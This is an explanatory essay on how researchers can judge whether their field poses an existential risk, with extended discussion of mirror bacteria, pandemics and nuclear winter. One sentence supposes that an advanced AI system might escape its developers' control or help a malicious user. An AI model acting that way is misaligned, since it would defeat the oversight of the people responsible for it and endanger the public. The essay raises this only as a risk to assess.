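# How scientists can assess whether their own field poses an existential risk, and what an analysis of safe practice involves

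## What would it mean for a field of research to pose an existential risk?

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose its prospects. Asteroids and supervolcanoes pose such risks, but humans have survived them for hundreds of thousands of years, which is decent evidence that humans will also survive them for the next hundred years. We have no such record with new technologies. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) therefore attributed most of the existential risk in the foreseeable future to human activity, especially to technologies that nobody has built yet. Because those technologies begin as research, the researchers whose work would create a danger are often the people best able to foresee it.

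Scientists could hardly have asked the question much earlier than they did. As Beard and Torres (2024) recount in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, before the second half of the twentieth century they agreed on no mechanism that could wipe humanity out, apart from the eventual running-down of the universe. Nuclear weapons changed that. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others declared that a war with hydrogen bombs might put an end to the human race. Their warning concerned what governments might do with a finished weapon. A scientist who assesses a field has to start earlier, with the research itself, and people have done this (or something close to it) in several fields:

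- In the 1940s, physicists at work on the first atomic bombs asked whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere.
- Nuclear reactors cannot destroy the planet, but a bad accident can do great harm, and engineers learned to calculate its chance before it happened.
- In 1974, molecular biologists who had learned to join DNA from different organisms (recombinant DNA) asked colleagues to put off certain experiments.
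- Physicists had to answer the fear that a particle collider might make a black hole, or some exotic form of matter, that would consume the Earth.
- Gain-of-function research, here meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful, raised the fear of a pandemic that starts in a laboratory.
- Some of the people who build advanced AI believe that it could one day threaten everyone.
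- Biologists have warned against making a mirror bacterium, a hypothetical organism built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses.

### Existential and global catastrophes

The term "existential risk" goes back to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly). Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war with conventional weapons falls outside the definition because Bostrom thought that humanity could eventually recover from it, although it would be horrible.

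His later paper narrowed the definition to premature extinction or the loss of potential for "desirable" development. He also extended the scope of a risk over time, so that an existential risk affects all or almost all future generations. Besides extinction, he listed permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never gets close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature it could achieve. He also listed two kinds of failure that occur when humanity reaches that level or afterward.

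In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk of such a catastrophe. The catastrophe could be extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, or a permanent dystopia.

One question these definitions leave open, which Hilary Greaves discusses in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, is whether to judge an event by its actual outcome or by what one could expect at the time. Suppose a war destroys every city and the survivors rebuild, although their chances of doing so were very low. The war was an existential catastrophe if we judge it by humanity's prospects the day after, but not if we judge it by the result. For most assessments, it is enough to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes human extinction or permanently destroys humanity's prospects, such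 as a disease that kills every human being.

A global catastrophe does very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. Proposed numerical thresholds differ widely. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the United Nations disaster-risk office and the International Science Council, lists thresholds of 10 million deaths, the death of 10% of the world's population, and the death of 25%. Upper estimates of about 20 million deaths put Covid-19 above the lowest threshold but far below the others. Even the highest estimate for the 1918 influenza, 100 million deaths, is 5.4% of the people then alive.

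### Hazard, risk, pathway and expected deaths

A hazard is something that can cause harm, however unlikely that harm is. Risk combines the chance of a harm with its size. A stock of lethal virus in a freezer is always a hazard, but the risk is small if the building is secure and most people are immune.

"Chance" here means probability given what people know. Bostrom gives the example of an empty cave, which is unsafe for anyone who cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it. He argues that the first atomic explosion carried an existential risk in the same sense, even though physicists now know it could not have ignited the atmosphere. So a field can pose an existential risk because nobody has checked whether it is safe, and a good assessment can remove that risk without changing the experiment.

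A pathway is the chain of steps by which research could lead to a given harm. Beard and Torres give the example of nuclear war, in which the weapons start firestorms, the fires send soot into the stratosphere, and famine follows. Writing the chain out shows where someone could break it. But Beard and Torres caution that the method works only if a few chains lead to the disaster and each is simple enough to model.

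Expected deaths are the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people is 8,000 expected deaths, the same as an accident that is certain to kill 8,000. This lets us compare very different dangers, but it leaves out everyone who would have lived later. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Nearly all the difference in deaths is between peace and the first war. But Parfit thought the difference in badness between the two wars was very much greater, because only the second would end human history.

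### Four ways in which research can be dangerous

Sometimes the experiment itself would do the harm, without anyone making a mistake or intending it. If a particle collision could create a black hole that sank to the centre of the Earth and grew there, thicker walls and better training would not prevent the harm. The assessor has to determine whether physics allows this process and whether it has already happened many times in nature without catastrophe.

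A hazard can also escape from a laboratory. The danger depends on how often containment (the barriers that keep the hazard where scientists study it) fails and on how the hazard behaves outside. Past accidents and the number of laboratories both help in estimating this danger. Suppose each laboratory has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious leak in a year. The yearly risk from any one laboratory is low, but a hundred such laboratories, if they fail independently, have about a 40% chance of at least one serious leak over fifty years.

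Accident records are much less useful for assessing the risk that someone will misuse a result. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice instead produced a modified mousepox virus with 100% mortality, and 50% even among vaccinated mice. The virus does not affect humans, but Bostrom was troubled that the work soon appeared in the open literature, because a similar change might make human smallpox deadlier. Laboratory containment cannot stop a published method from spreading, and a hostile reader will look for the weakest safeguard, whereas accidents happen at random. An assessor has to ask who could use the result, what skills they would need, and how much the publication adds to what they could already find out.

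Work that is harmless in itself can bring a dangerous step within reach. Research on mirror-image molecules need not endanger anyone, but it could make it easier to assemble a living mirror cell. Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, where most are beneficial or do tolerable damage but a "black ball" would destroy the civilisation that invents it (Sundaram, 2023, *Existential Risk and Science Governance*). Assessing this kind of danger is mostly forecasting, because the assessor has to judge where the work is heading, who might take the dangerous step, and whether it will still be possible to stop just before it.

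A field can be dangerous in more than one of these ways, and the ways can overlap. Bostrom discusses microscopic self-replicating robots. Engineers could prevent accidents by making the robots depend on a rare chemical, or by avoiding self-replication altogether. But a military programme might not accept those limits, in which case an estimate of accident risk that assumed careful civilian engineers would be wrong, even if its engineering analysis was sound. Advanced AI is harder still to assess, because a system might do harm during a test, get out of its developers' control, help a malicious user, or speed up the development of a more dangerous successor.

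All this suggests that the sensible unit to assess is normally a line of work, meaning a group of projects that share methods and aims and could therefore lead to harm by the same pathway. A whole discipline is usually too broad, and the question "Is biology an existential risk?" has no useful answer. Recombinant DNA scientists assessed risk more usefully at their 1975 conference at Asilomar in California. As Sundaram describes, they matched levels of containment to the estimated risk of particular experiments and recommended putting off a few types, including some with DNA from disease-causing organisms. A single experiment or laboratory can be too narrow a unit, because the danger may come from where a series of experiments leads or from the combined risk of a hundred laboratories.

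### The objection that the definitions carry values

Some of the strongest criticism of these ideas comes from inside the field. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked at existential risk research centres in Oxford and Cambridge when they wrote the first version of *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argue in that paper and in their 2024 chapter that the standard definitions rest on moral views that most people do not share. Under Bostrom's typology, extinction in a nuclear war and a billion years of fair and sustainable human life without major technological progress are both existential catastrophes, though few people would put them in the same class.

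Ord's definition avoids this by leaving "potential" open. He hopes that humanity will first make itself safe and only then reflect at length on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify the threats to a thing before knowing what it is. They also find the definitions too vague for repeatable work, because they don't specify how much potential must be lost, how permanently, or how likely the loss must be. Two assessors with the same evidence could disagree about whether a field qualifies, and the definitions would not settle the disagreement. The vagueness also often leads journalists to report Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe this century as a chance of extinction, which is a much narrower category.

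Cremer and Kemp also criticize the field's method. They say writers on existential risk mostly list hazards and ask whether each could kill everyone, whereas specialists in disaster risk also ask how exposed and vulnerable people are and whether the response could itself do damage. Their example is spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. The spraying might look tolerable on its own, but if a war or a solar flare stopped it for long enough, the warming it had masked would arrive very quickly. Cremer and Kemp would rather ask how much a process adds to the overall likelihood of extinction, and by what plausible pathways. They also distrust expected-value arguments, because multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous guessed value gives a result that looks more scientific than it is.

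Much of the complaint about values no longer applies if the assessor asks only about extinction. Virologists and epidemiologists can work out whether a virus could kill everyone without agreeing on why extinction would be bad. Bostrom thinks it would be bad because of the people who would never live, while the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns points to the suffering and trauma it could cause. Cremer and Kemp accept this separation and recommend that scholars study the causes of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics. Even Bostrom says that his definition does not require an existential catastrophe to be bad all things considered.

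This reply does not work for the other half of the definition, because nobody can decide whether a lasting dictatorship has destroyed humanity's prospects without some view of which prospects matter. Deciding whether a small chance is acceptable also depends on values. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths if we count only people now alive, but ten billion expected lives lost if we add the 10¹⁶ future lives (ten million billion) in Bostrom's most conservative estimate.

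The complaint about method seems right for some dangers and irrelevant to others. A society's vulnerability matters a great deal if a pathogen escapes, because immunity, hospitals and food supplies could decide whether the outbreak stays local or becomes a global catastrophe. But no society could prepare for an experiment that would consume the planet, so vulnerability hardly matters in that case.

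### The order of the questions

An assessor who takes all this on board has six things to find out, roughly in this order:

1. Route: by what pathway could this line of work lead to a catastrophe?
2. Severity: would the pathway end in extinction or permanent ruin, or in a disaster from which humanity would recover?
3. Possibility: can theory, or the record of what nature has already done, rule it out?
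4. Probability: if not, how likely is it, and how far can anyone trust the figure?
5. Tolerability: is that chance small enough to accept for the sake of what the research offers, and who should decide?
6. Safeguards: what would make the work safe enough to continue, and at what point should it stop?

An assessor considers severity before possibility because severity determines how strong the evidence of safety has to be. The order is not strict. A new safeguard changes the probability, and if someone discovers a new route to catastrophe, the assessor has to start again.

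## How can researchers find a route from their work to a catastrophe?

Nobody can put a probability on a chain of events that nobody has thought of. Hazard identification, the search for ways in which things could go badly wrong, therefore comes before any calculation. At this stage the assessor doesn't need to know whether a pathway is likely, only whether each step is possible and whether anything known would break the chain. The search has four steps:

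1. Describe the end product as if it already existed, because the danger may lie there even if the next experiment is harmless.
2. Ask what normally limits such a thing. A bacterium that divided every hour, and whose descendants never died, would become about 17 million bacteria in a day, so something must be holding ordinary bacteria back.
3. Check whether each limit would still apply. Losing one may not matter if the others remain, so the worrying cases are those where a single property removes several at once.
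4. Take the answers to specialists in every discipline they depend on. A chemist can make a new molecule without knowing what eats bacteria in a pond.

The description of the end product has to be narrow. In the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the proceedings of a US workshop, the law professor Alta Charo recalls that the 2016 worldwide threat assessment listed gene editing as a weapon of mass destruction. Later editions called it a technology to watch, and eventually they left it out. A technique with so many uses is too broad to assess, as is a whole discipline. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan similarly complained that public debate about gain-of-function research during the Covid-19 pandemic stopped distinguishing the few worrying experiments from ordinary biology.

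### Features that should prompt a full assessment

A full assessment takes many people a long time, so nobody can do one for every project. Five features suggest that a line of work needs one:

- Self-replication or self-spread. A tonne of poison is still a tonne after it escapes, but an organism or a self-copying program can grow from an amount too small to notice.
- No natural precedent. If nature has never run the process, the assessor has only theory and analogies to go on.
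- Worldwide reach. Distance protects most people from most accidents, but not from something that travellers, ocean currents or computer networks can carry everywhere.
- Irreversibility. Engineers often make a technology safe by learning from its failures, and that doesn't work if nobody can undo the first one.
- No known defence. If no treatment or barrier would work after an escape, all of the safety has to come from preventing the escape.

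None of these features is alarming alone. Measles spreads by itself, and some vaccines contain live viruses that replicate. The features are reasons to investigate further, and an assessor who does may well find nothing. A mirror bacterium might have all five, so it is a good case for showing how the method works and where it lacks evidence.

### Molecular handedness

Many molecules are chiral, meaning they come in two forms that are mirror images but don't match, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses right-handed building blocks for its DNA and left-handed ones (amino acids) for its proteins, and nobody is sure why. Cooper and Sweere (2026) explain in *Microbial Primer* that the opposite arrangement should work just as well. Mirror DNA would store the same information, and mirror enzymes would carry out the same reactions on mirror molecules.

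Problems arise when mirror molecules meet ordinary ones, because much of biology depends on one molecule fitting another. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the synthetic biologist Katarzyna Adamala compares the problem to a left glove that won't fit a right hand. Ting Zhu (2025), whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror molecules, gives the example of mirror glucose, which tastes as sweet as ordinary glucose but provides no calories because our enzymes can't process it. Mirror molecules can also persist, as in an experiment Cooper and Sweere describe, in which researchers could still detect mirror DNA in pond water after a year, whereas ordinary DNA lasted a day.

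Evolution changes organisms a little at a time, so it could not have turned an existing organism into its mirror image, which would have required reversing all its molecules at once. If mirror bacteria ever exist, it will almost certainly be because somebody made them.

### How the warning came about

Louis Pasteur proposed the idea of a mirror-image living world in 1860. As recently as 2019, participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop favoured the creation of mirror bacteria as a research goal. In the same year Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, began to fund biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including work on mirror life. Esvelt had pioneered gene drives, which can spread a genetic change through a whole population, and then urged caution with them.

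According to Ornes's *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, Esvelt then read about how fast microbes grow, what preys on them and how immune systems fight them, and came to suspect that nobody had seriously examined the threat. To him, the path to global annihilation looked almost too direct. But he wasn't an expert in all of these fields, so he started calling people who were. In February 2022, at a restaurant outside Washington, he described his concerns to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford. He hoped Relman would tell him he was wrong, but Relman was troubled by what he heard.

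That was sensible, because a pathway that crosses several disciplines can look solid to someone who knows only one of them. By December 2024 the group had grown to 38 people, who published a warning in the journal *Science*. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) summarised an analysis set out in a separate 299-page technical report. The group's expertise ranged from synthetic biology and immunology to microbial ecology and the search for life on other planets. It included two Nobel laureates, according to two of the authors writing in Think Global Health.

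Most of the 38 scientists who signed the warning about mirror bacteria had at first doubted that the bacteria could pose a major risk, and some had hoped to create them one day. The warning is somewhat more credible because these people argued against their own ambitions. But people who sign a warning are not a random sample of biologists, so the argument must be judged on its evidence.

### Could anyone make one, and what would it eat?

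Experiments show that chemists can make mirror DNA more than a thousand units long and some large working mirror proteins, but the feasibility of a whole mirror cell is inferred. Adamala and colleagues think that someone could eventually assemble one from such parts, or convert an ordinary bacterium step by step. Nobody has done either, or even assembled a living cell from non-living parts using ordinary molecules.

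Zhu is the best-placed sceptic because he has tried to make some of the parts. His group took nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, the longest anyone had reported. The group has been working on a simplified mirror ribosome (the structure in which cells make proteins) since 2016, and Zhu expects that to take years more. He concludes that a mirror organism is well beyond present-day science, and he doubts that the evidence supports step-by-step conversion at all.

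On the other side, Adamala and colleagues estimate that mirror microbes are at least a decade away, and The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports an estimate of ten to 30 years and about half a billion dollars. These figures are judgements about how quickly researchers will overcome the obstacles, and there is no record of similar projects to check them against. A long timeline makes the problem less urgent, but it doesn't rule out the route unless the obstacles turn out to be permanent.

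Most of the world's food would have the wrong handedness for a mirror bacterium, but some nutrients have no handedness, including ammonium, phosphate and several common carbon sources. Cooper and Sweere use *Escherichia coli*, a standard laboratory bacterium, as their model. It can grow on several of these carbon sources alone and live on as little as 20 micrograms per litre of a suitable one.

If an ordinary bacterium grows on food without handedness, its mirror twin should grow on the same food equally well, because chemistry works the same way in a mirror. An experiment on a harmless organism is therefore good evidence about how a dangerous one that nobody has made would grow in a flask. For soil, lakes and animals' bodies, Cooper and Sweere infer from the nutrients present that mirror bacteria would grow more slowly but wouldn't starve. They acknowledge that the many unfamiliar molecules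 in a natural environment might poison the bacteria, although the limited research so far suggests that this happens only at unnaturally high concentrations.

### Would immune systems stop it?

The innate immune system, the body's first line of defence, recognises bacteria by molecules that fit its receptors, and nearly all of these molecules are chiral. Later defences, such as most antibodies, depend on immune cells cutting up bacterial proteins and displaying the pieces, and usually also on alarm signals from the innate system. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist being cut up and don't reliably provoke antibodies. Adamala and colleagues infer from this direct evidence about molecules that a whole mirror bacterium would escape much of the immune response.

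Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and the gut lining, and a healthy immune system clears them. The fear is that mirror bacteria would enter the same way and keep multiplying. They would not need to be specialised pathogens, and they might kill by sheer numbers even without toxins.

Some immune defences don't depend on handedness. Immune cells can swallow latex beads, and the reactive chemicals they use to attack what they swallow should damage mirror cells too. The immune system can also detect some mirror molecules. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* describes a vaccine against part of the anthrax bacterium's outer capsule, which consists of right-handed amino acids. The vaccine produced antibodies that helped immune cells to engulf the target. Zhu adds that complex sugars are less uniform in their handedness than proteins or DNA, so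 a whole mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger response than mirror proteins do alone. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reports that a critic named Perrin thought the discussion had neglected the immune system's capacity to respond and the large range of existing drugs.

The surviving defences can partly make up for the loss if they work in parallel with the impaired ones, but if they work in series, one broken step can stop the whole response. To judge the likely effect, Cooper and Sweere look at people born with genetic defects that disable one major part of the immune system. Two such defects, one in detecting microbes and the other in displaying their proteins, cause severe infections from early life and kill 40% or more of patients despite aggressive treatment. A mirror bacterium would probably impair more mechanisms than either defect. Cooper and Sweere acknowledge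 that this is an argument from analogy, but it shows that losing one part of the immune system can be enough to cause fatal infections.

The claim that mirror bacteria could infect a huge range of animal and plant species is less well supported than the claim about humans. Animals and plants also recognise microbes largely by chiral molecules, but biologists have studied the immune systems of plants and invertebrates much less.

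### Predators, viruses and spread

The most common cause of death among bacteria is infection by phages, viruses that attack only bacteria. A phage reproduces by making the bacterium's own machinery read the phage's genes, and a mirror bacterium's machinery could not read them. No one has tested this on a mirror bacterium, but it follows so directly from basic biochemistry that it is probably the firmest inference in the argument. The claim about larger predators, such as the single-celled protists that graze on bacteria, is weaker. Adamala and colleagues infer that these predators would have trouble finding and digesting mirror bacteria, though they might still engulf them. The paper therefore says that mirror bacteria would be resistant to natural phages, but only that they "may be" resistant to many predators.

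So a mirror bacterium would feed less well than its rivals but die less often. Andrew Ellington, a biologist sceptical of the warning, has objected that mirror organisms would be at a competitive disadvantage in nature. In May 2026, *Ecological constraints to mirror life*, by Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues, put this objection in mathematical form and concluded that mirror organisms were "highly unlikely" to establish themselves widely. In one of the paper's models, a few mirror cells arrive where several species are competing for food. The mirror cells use ordinary food less well than their natural counterparts do, and the mirror food that would suit them hardly exists. If both kinds die at the same rate, the mirror cells decline.

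The result can change if the mirror cells die more slowly, and a simpler model in the same paper's supplement shows why. Suppose a natural and a mirror strain need the same scarce nutrient. Natural cells take it up at rate *A* and die at rate *D*, and mirror cells do so at rates *a* and *d*. When an amount *Z* of the nutrient is free, the natural strain grows at a rate of *AZ* − *D* per cell. It therefore multiplies and uses up the nutrient until *Z* has fallen to *D*/*A*, where births just balance deaths. The first mirror cells to arrive then grow at a rate of

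*aZ* − *d* = *aD*/*A* − *d*,

which is above zero whenever *a*/*d* is greater than *A*/*D*. A mirror strain that takes up the nutrient half as well as its rival can still invade if it dies less than half as fast.

Agashe, Binder and colleagues (2026) replied in July in *Comment on “Ecological constraints to mirror life”*. All six had worked on the technical report. They accept the equations but dispute the conclusion, which they think holds generally only if handedness makes no difference to how bacteria die. In surface waters, living soils and animal tissue, phages, grazers, rival microbes and immune cells often do most of the killing, and a mirror bacterium would escape much of it. They add that animals could keep reintroducing it to places where it couldn't survive unaided. Pla-Mauri and colleagues also describe a diverse ecosystem as a kind of firewall, but Agashe, Binder and colleagues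 reply that invasive species establish themselves fairly often even in the species-rich tropics.

The reply seems right that "highly unlikely" is a stronger conclusion than the models support. The models give a condition for invasion, and whether a real lake or soil meets it depends on death rates that someone would have to measure. But the lack of measurements also weakens the case for alarm. No one knows how much more slowly a mirror bacterium would die in any particular environment, or whether that would make up for its poorer diet, so the evidence on spread is an inference from models and from the behaviour of invasive species. Still, the critics need a stronger result. They have to show that mirror bacteria would fail nearly everywhere, because the warning holds if the bacteria succeed in just enough places to keep infecting people, animals and crops.

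### Could people fight back?

Some antibiotics have no handedness, or come as a mixture of both forms, and Cooper and Sweere expect drugs in two such families to remain potent. Chemists could also make mirror versions of other antibiotics. Both points partly support Perrin. But *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* reports that antibiotics bound less strongly to mirror targets in computer simulations. A drug that works in a dish may also fail to cure a patient, because antibiotics normally rely on the immune system to clear the infection. People with severely weakened immunity can die despite taking antibiotics, and if mirror bacteria escape immune clearance, every patient would be in that position. Researchers have tested the drugs on ordinary bacteria and seen how immunodeficient patients fare, but they are inferring the outcome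 of mirror infections from that evidence.

The prospects look much worse outdoors. A mirror phage could reduce the population of mirror bacteria, but a predator that depends on a single prey usually starts to die out before it has killed all of it. According to the technical report, which Micah Hanks quotes in *The Debrief*, mirror phages have "little realistic prospect" of preventing large and irreversible harm. Pla-Mauri and colleagues also found in their models that an antibiotic that worked against mirror bacteria in laboratory tests could help those bacteria invade a natural community, by killing the ordinary bacteria that would otherwise have crowded them out. These conclusions come from ecological theory rather than trials, but treating the world's soils and oceans with anything would plainly be difficult.

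### Where the dispute stands in late 2026

Esvelt and Ellington took part in the same discussions at the two-day National Academies workshop in September 2025. Its proceedings record individual speakers' views, not a consensus. Karl Thompson, a member of the planning committee, noted that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking and that views varied on how mirror cells would fare in nature. Other speakers pointed out that biologists have studied only organisms that survived. The fossil record contains many that didn't, and a mirror bacterium might also have failed to survive.

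Ellington's position is more mixed than his original objection implies. He suggested that making a mirror ribosome might be a red line, because it could open a route to self-replication. He also considered some basic questions open, such as how the immune system would respond to mirror organisms and whether natural predators could attack them. Zhu wants a mirror ribosome for drug discovery and thinks it is premature to restrict basic research over such a distant danger.

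Later publications have not closed the gap. Cooper and Sweere (October 2026) still consider the dangers serious enough that researchers should avoid experimenting with actual mirror bacteria. In November, the research organisation RAND published *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, in which Kalra, Glickstein and colleagues (2026) estimate that mirror life could be 10 to 30 years away, the same range that two of the *Science* authors had given.

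These publications are not independent of one another. Cooper signed the *Science* article, as did one of the RAND guide's authors. Sweere works at the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that paid for the National Academies workshop. Its advisory committee consists of eleven of the *Science* authors. Zhu also has a stake, because restrictions could affect his research. An outsider does better to ask which claims someone could test than to count the publications on each side.

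Researchers could test several of them without a mirror bacterium. They could expose animals or lab-grown miniature organs to mirror components that both camps agree on, and measure how quickly and strongly the immune system responds. They could also grow ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients, which by symmetry would indicate how mirror bacteria would fare on natural nutrients.

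## How can an existential threat be told from a disaster humanity would recover from?

Researchers who find a pathway to disaster still don't know how far the damage would go. Unprecedented events often harm people, but almost none of them pose a risk of extinction. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg explain this in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020) with three layers of defence. To be existential, a danger has to start despite efforts to prevent it, then reach a global scale despite efforts to stop it. Finally, it has to kill everyone or stop the survivors from ever recovering, even though people live all over the planet and some have years of food stored.

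### The chance of getting through all three layers

The chance *p* that a danger causes extinction within some period is the product of three other chances:

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the chance that the danger causes a catastrophe, *g* is the chance that such a catastrophe becomes global, and *e* is the chance that such a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a line of virus research has a 1 in 100 chance of starting a deadly outbreak this century, that 1 in 10 such outbreaks would become a global catastrophe, and that 1 in 1,000 of those catastrophes would kill everyone. The chance of extinction is then 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The chance of a global catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, which is a thousand times higher. Two virologists could agree on the first two numbers and still disagree enormously about the chance of extinction,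 because they disagree about how likely a global catastrophe is to kill everyone.

Halving any of the three factors halves *p*, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise looking for the factor that is easiest to halve. But safer laboratories (a lower *c*) or faster vaccines (a lower *g*) would also make global catastrophes short of extinction less likely, while a well-stocked refuge on a remote island would lower only *e*.

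The chances *g* and *e* are conditional, which is easy to get wrong. To estimate *e*, an assessor has to assume that the response has already failed. If countries couldn't contain the outbreak because they were at war, the war may also have emptied the food stores that survivors would need, which would make *e* higher than in peacetime. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave such interactions out of their calculation, but they give the example of traffic restrictions, which might slow both a pandemic and the search for a treatment.

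### Four tests for the last stage

Nobody has any data on *e*, because humanity has never gone extinct. What a researcher can do is ask how the harm would finish off the species. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish dangers that are everywhere, dangers that people carry with them, and deliberate attackers who track people down. Other dangers work indirectly, by ruining the environment or by taking away an ability that people need in order to survive in the long run. These distinctions suggest four tests:

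- Does the harm reach isolated groups? The assessor should name a few, such as a submarine crew and a people with no outside contact, and say how the harm would get to each. A toxin throughout the atmosphere would reach them all, but a virus would need a carrier. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think it too unlikely that a harm would reach everyone by chance.
- Does it persist or renew itself? Some people are cut off for months at a time, so a short-lived harm could miss them. A harm that lives on in animals or soil, as biologists fear mirror bacteria would, could still be there when they came out.
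- Does it destroy the food supply? For extinction, what matters is the worst year in the best place. If the world's harvest fell by 90%, the famine would have no precedent, but the remaining 10% could still feed hundreds of millions of people.
- Would survivors keep enough people and knowledge to rebuild? They would have to be able to find one another, and some of them would have to know how to grow food without fuel or factory-made fertiliser.

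To kill everyone directly, a harm has to be lethal, reach everyone and last longer than survivors can hide. Meeting one condition is not enough, since a very deadly harm may end before it reaches remote islands, and one that reaches everyone may be too weak to kill them. If a harm fails any of these conditions, the assessor still has to check whether survivors would have enough food and could rebuild.

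### Reactor accidents and natural pandemics

A reactor accident is fairly easy to classify as a disaster humanity would recover from. In 2011, a tsunami caused an accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant that forced many people from their homes. But radioactive material decays rather than multiplying, and it mostly becomes more dilute as it spreads. People can leave the worst areas, and food can come from elsewhere. So *c* may be high enough to worry about, but *g* is close to zero.

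A natural pandemic can become global, but it usually stops short of killing everyone, because an infection needs people to carry it and leaves many of those it infects alive and immune. It also leaves farms, tools and libraries intact. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, points out in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that even a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people. He thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

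That total is less reassuring if the survivors are scattered at random. A city of a million would have about a hundred people left, and most villages would have nobody. But real survivors would not be a random sample, because communities that cut themselves off in time might survive with their families and skills intact. The limits on natural diseases may not apply if someone designs a pathogen to spread widely before anyone falls ill, or releases several pathogens at once, so those limits are much weaker evidence about engineered pandemics than about natural ones.

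### Nuclear war

Nuclear war is a harder case, because it could kill most of humanity without killing all of it. The blasts would kill people in and around the targets. In the 1980s, scientists realised that the fires might do more harm than the blasts, by lifting enough soot into the upper atmosphere to block sunlight and cool the whole planet, an effect called nuclear winter. The best known of their studies, published in 1983, is called TTAPS after its authors' initials. Nuclear winter matters to the question of extinction because it would reach countries that had taken no part in the war.

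Part of this mechanism has since been observed. After forest fires in Canada in 2017, sunlight heated the smoke and lifted it higher. Schiff's *Nuclear Winter Update* cites satellite data showing soot at least 20 kilometres above the base of the stratosphere. Those fires put at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, whereas the largest nuclear wars in recent models produce 150 million tonnes.

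In 2022 a team of climate, crop and fishery modellers estimated how many people would starve after a nuclear war. In their largest scenario, Russia and the United States with its allies use 4,400 weapons, which kill 360 million people directly. More than 5 billion people have no food by the end of the second year, and three to four years after the war the world's crops provide about 90% fewer calories. A war between India and Pakistan with 500 weapons produces less than a third as much soot but still leaves 2.5 billion people without food.

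These figures depend heavily on what people do after the war. The modellers assumed that all international food trade would stop, that each country would turn half of its livestock grain over to people, and that it would share out its food to keep as many people as possible alive and give the others nothing. In the same models, there is enough food for everyone after the India–Pakistan war if people everywhere eat all the grain, waste nothing and share food equally across the world. The soot is the same in both cases, so the difference between 2.5 billion deaths and none comes entirely from assumptions about behaviour.

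In *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine*, Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024) looked for the best possible response to the 150-million-tonne case, with and without trade. They considered foods that need little sunlight, such as protein from single-celled organisms. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* summarises this line of research as finding that fast adaptation and continued trade could prevent many, and perhaps all, of the famine deaths.

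This shows what might be possible rather than what would happen. Trade may be the weak point. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) modelled the food trade network in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* and found that many countries could lose 50–100% of their food imports after a sudden loss of sunlight. Several of these researchers, including some who worked on the hopeful study, belong to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which exists to prepare for such a famine.

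The 2022 estimates could also be too low. A study of frost-resistant crops in New Zealand, *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, notes that the estimates leave out damage to crops from extra ultraviolet light. Bombed countries would also make much less fertiliser and pesticide, which would reduce harvests more than the cold alone would.

The most recent official review, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), did not settle the numbers. The US Congress requested the review, and the committee assessed existing research without doing new modelling. It did not say what outcome would follow from a war of a given size, and its task excluded radioactive fallout. It found that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than countries now have. Its own scenario for a large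 war uses 2,000, less than half the 4,400 in the 2022 estimate. The committee also found that uncertainty builds up from the choice of targets through to the harvest, and is especially large for the fires and for human behaviour. That is a good reason to distrust any precise death toll, but it doesn't show that the real figure would be low. In October 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) still described scientists as divided.

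Even if the 2022 estimate for the largest war is right, it doesn't establish extinction. The estimate starts from a population of 6.7 billion, so about a billion people would still be alive after two years. The soot would reach every continent, but it would not kill anyone directly or renew itself. Its effects on the climate would last about a decade and be worst in the first few years. Some places would fare much better than others. In the models, Australians still have enough to eat because their wheat does comparatively well in the cold.

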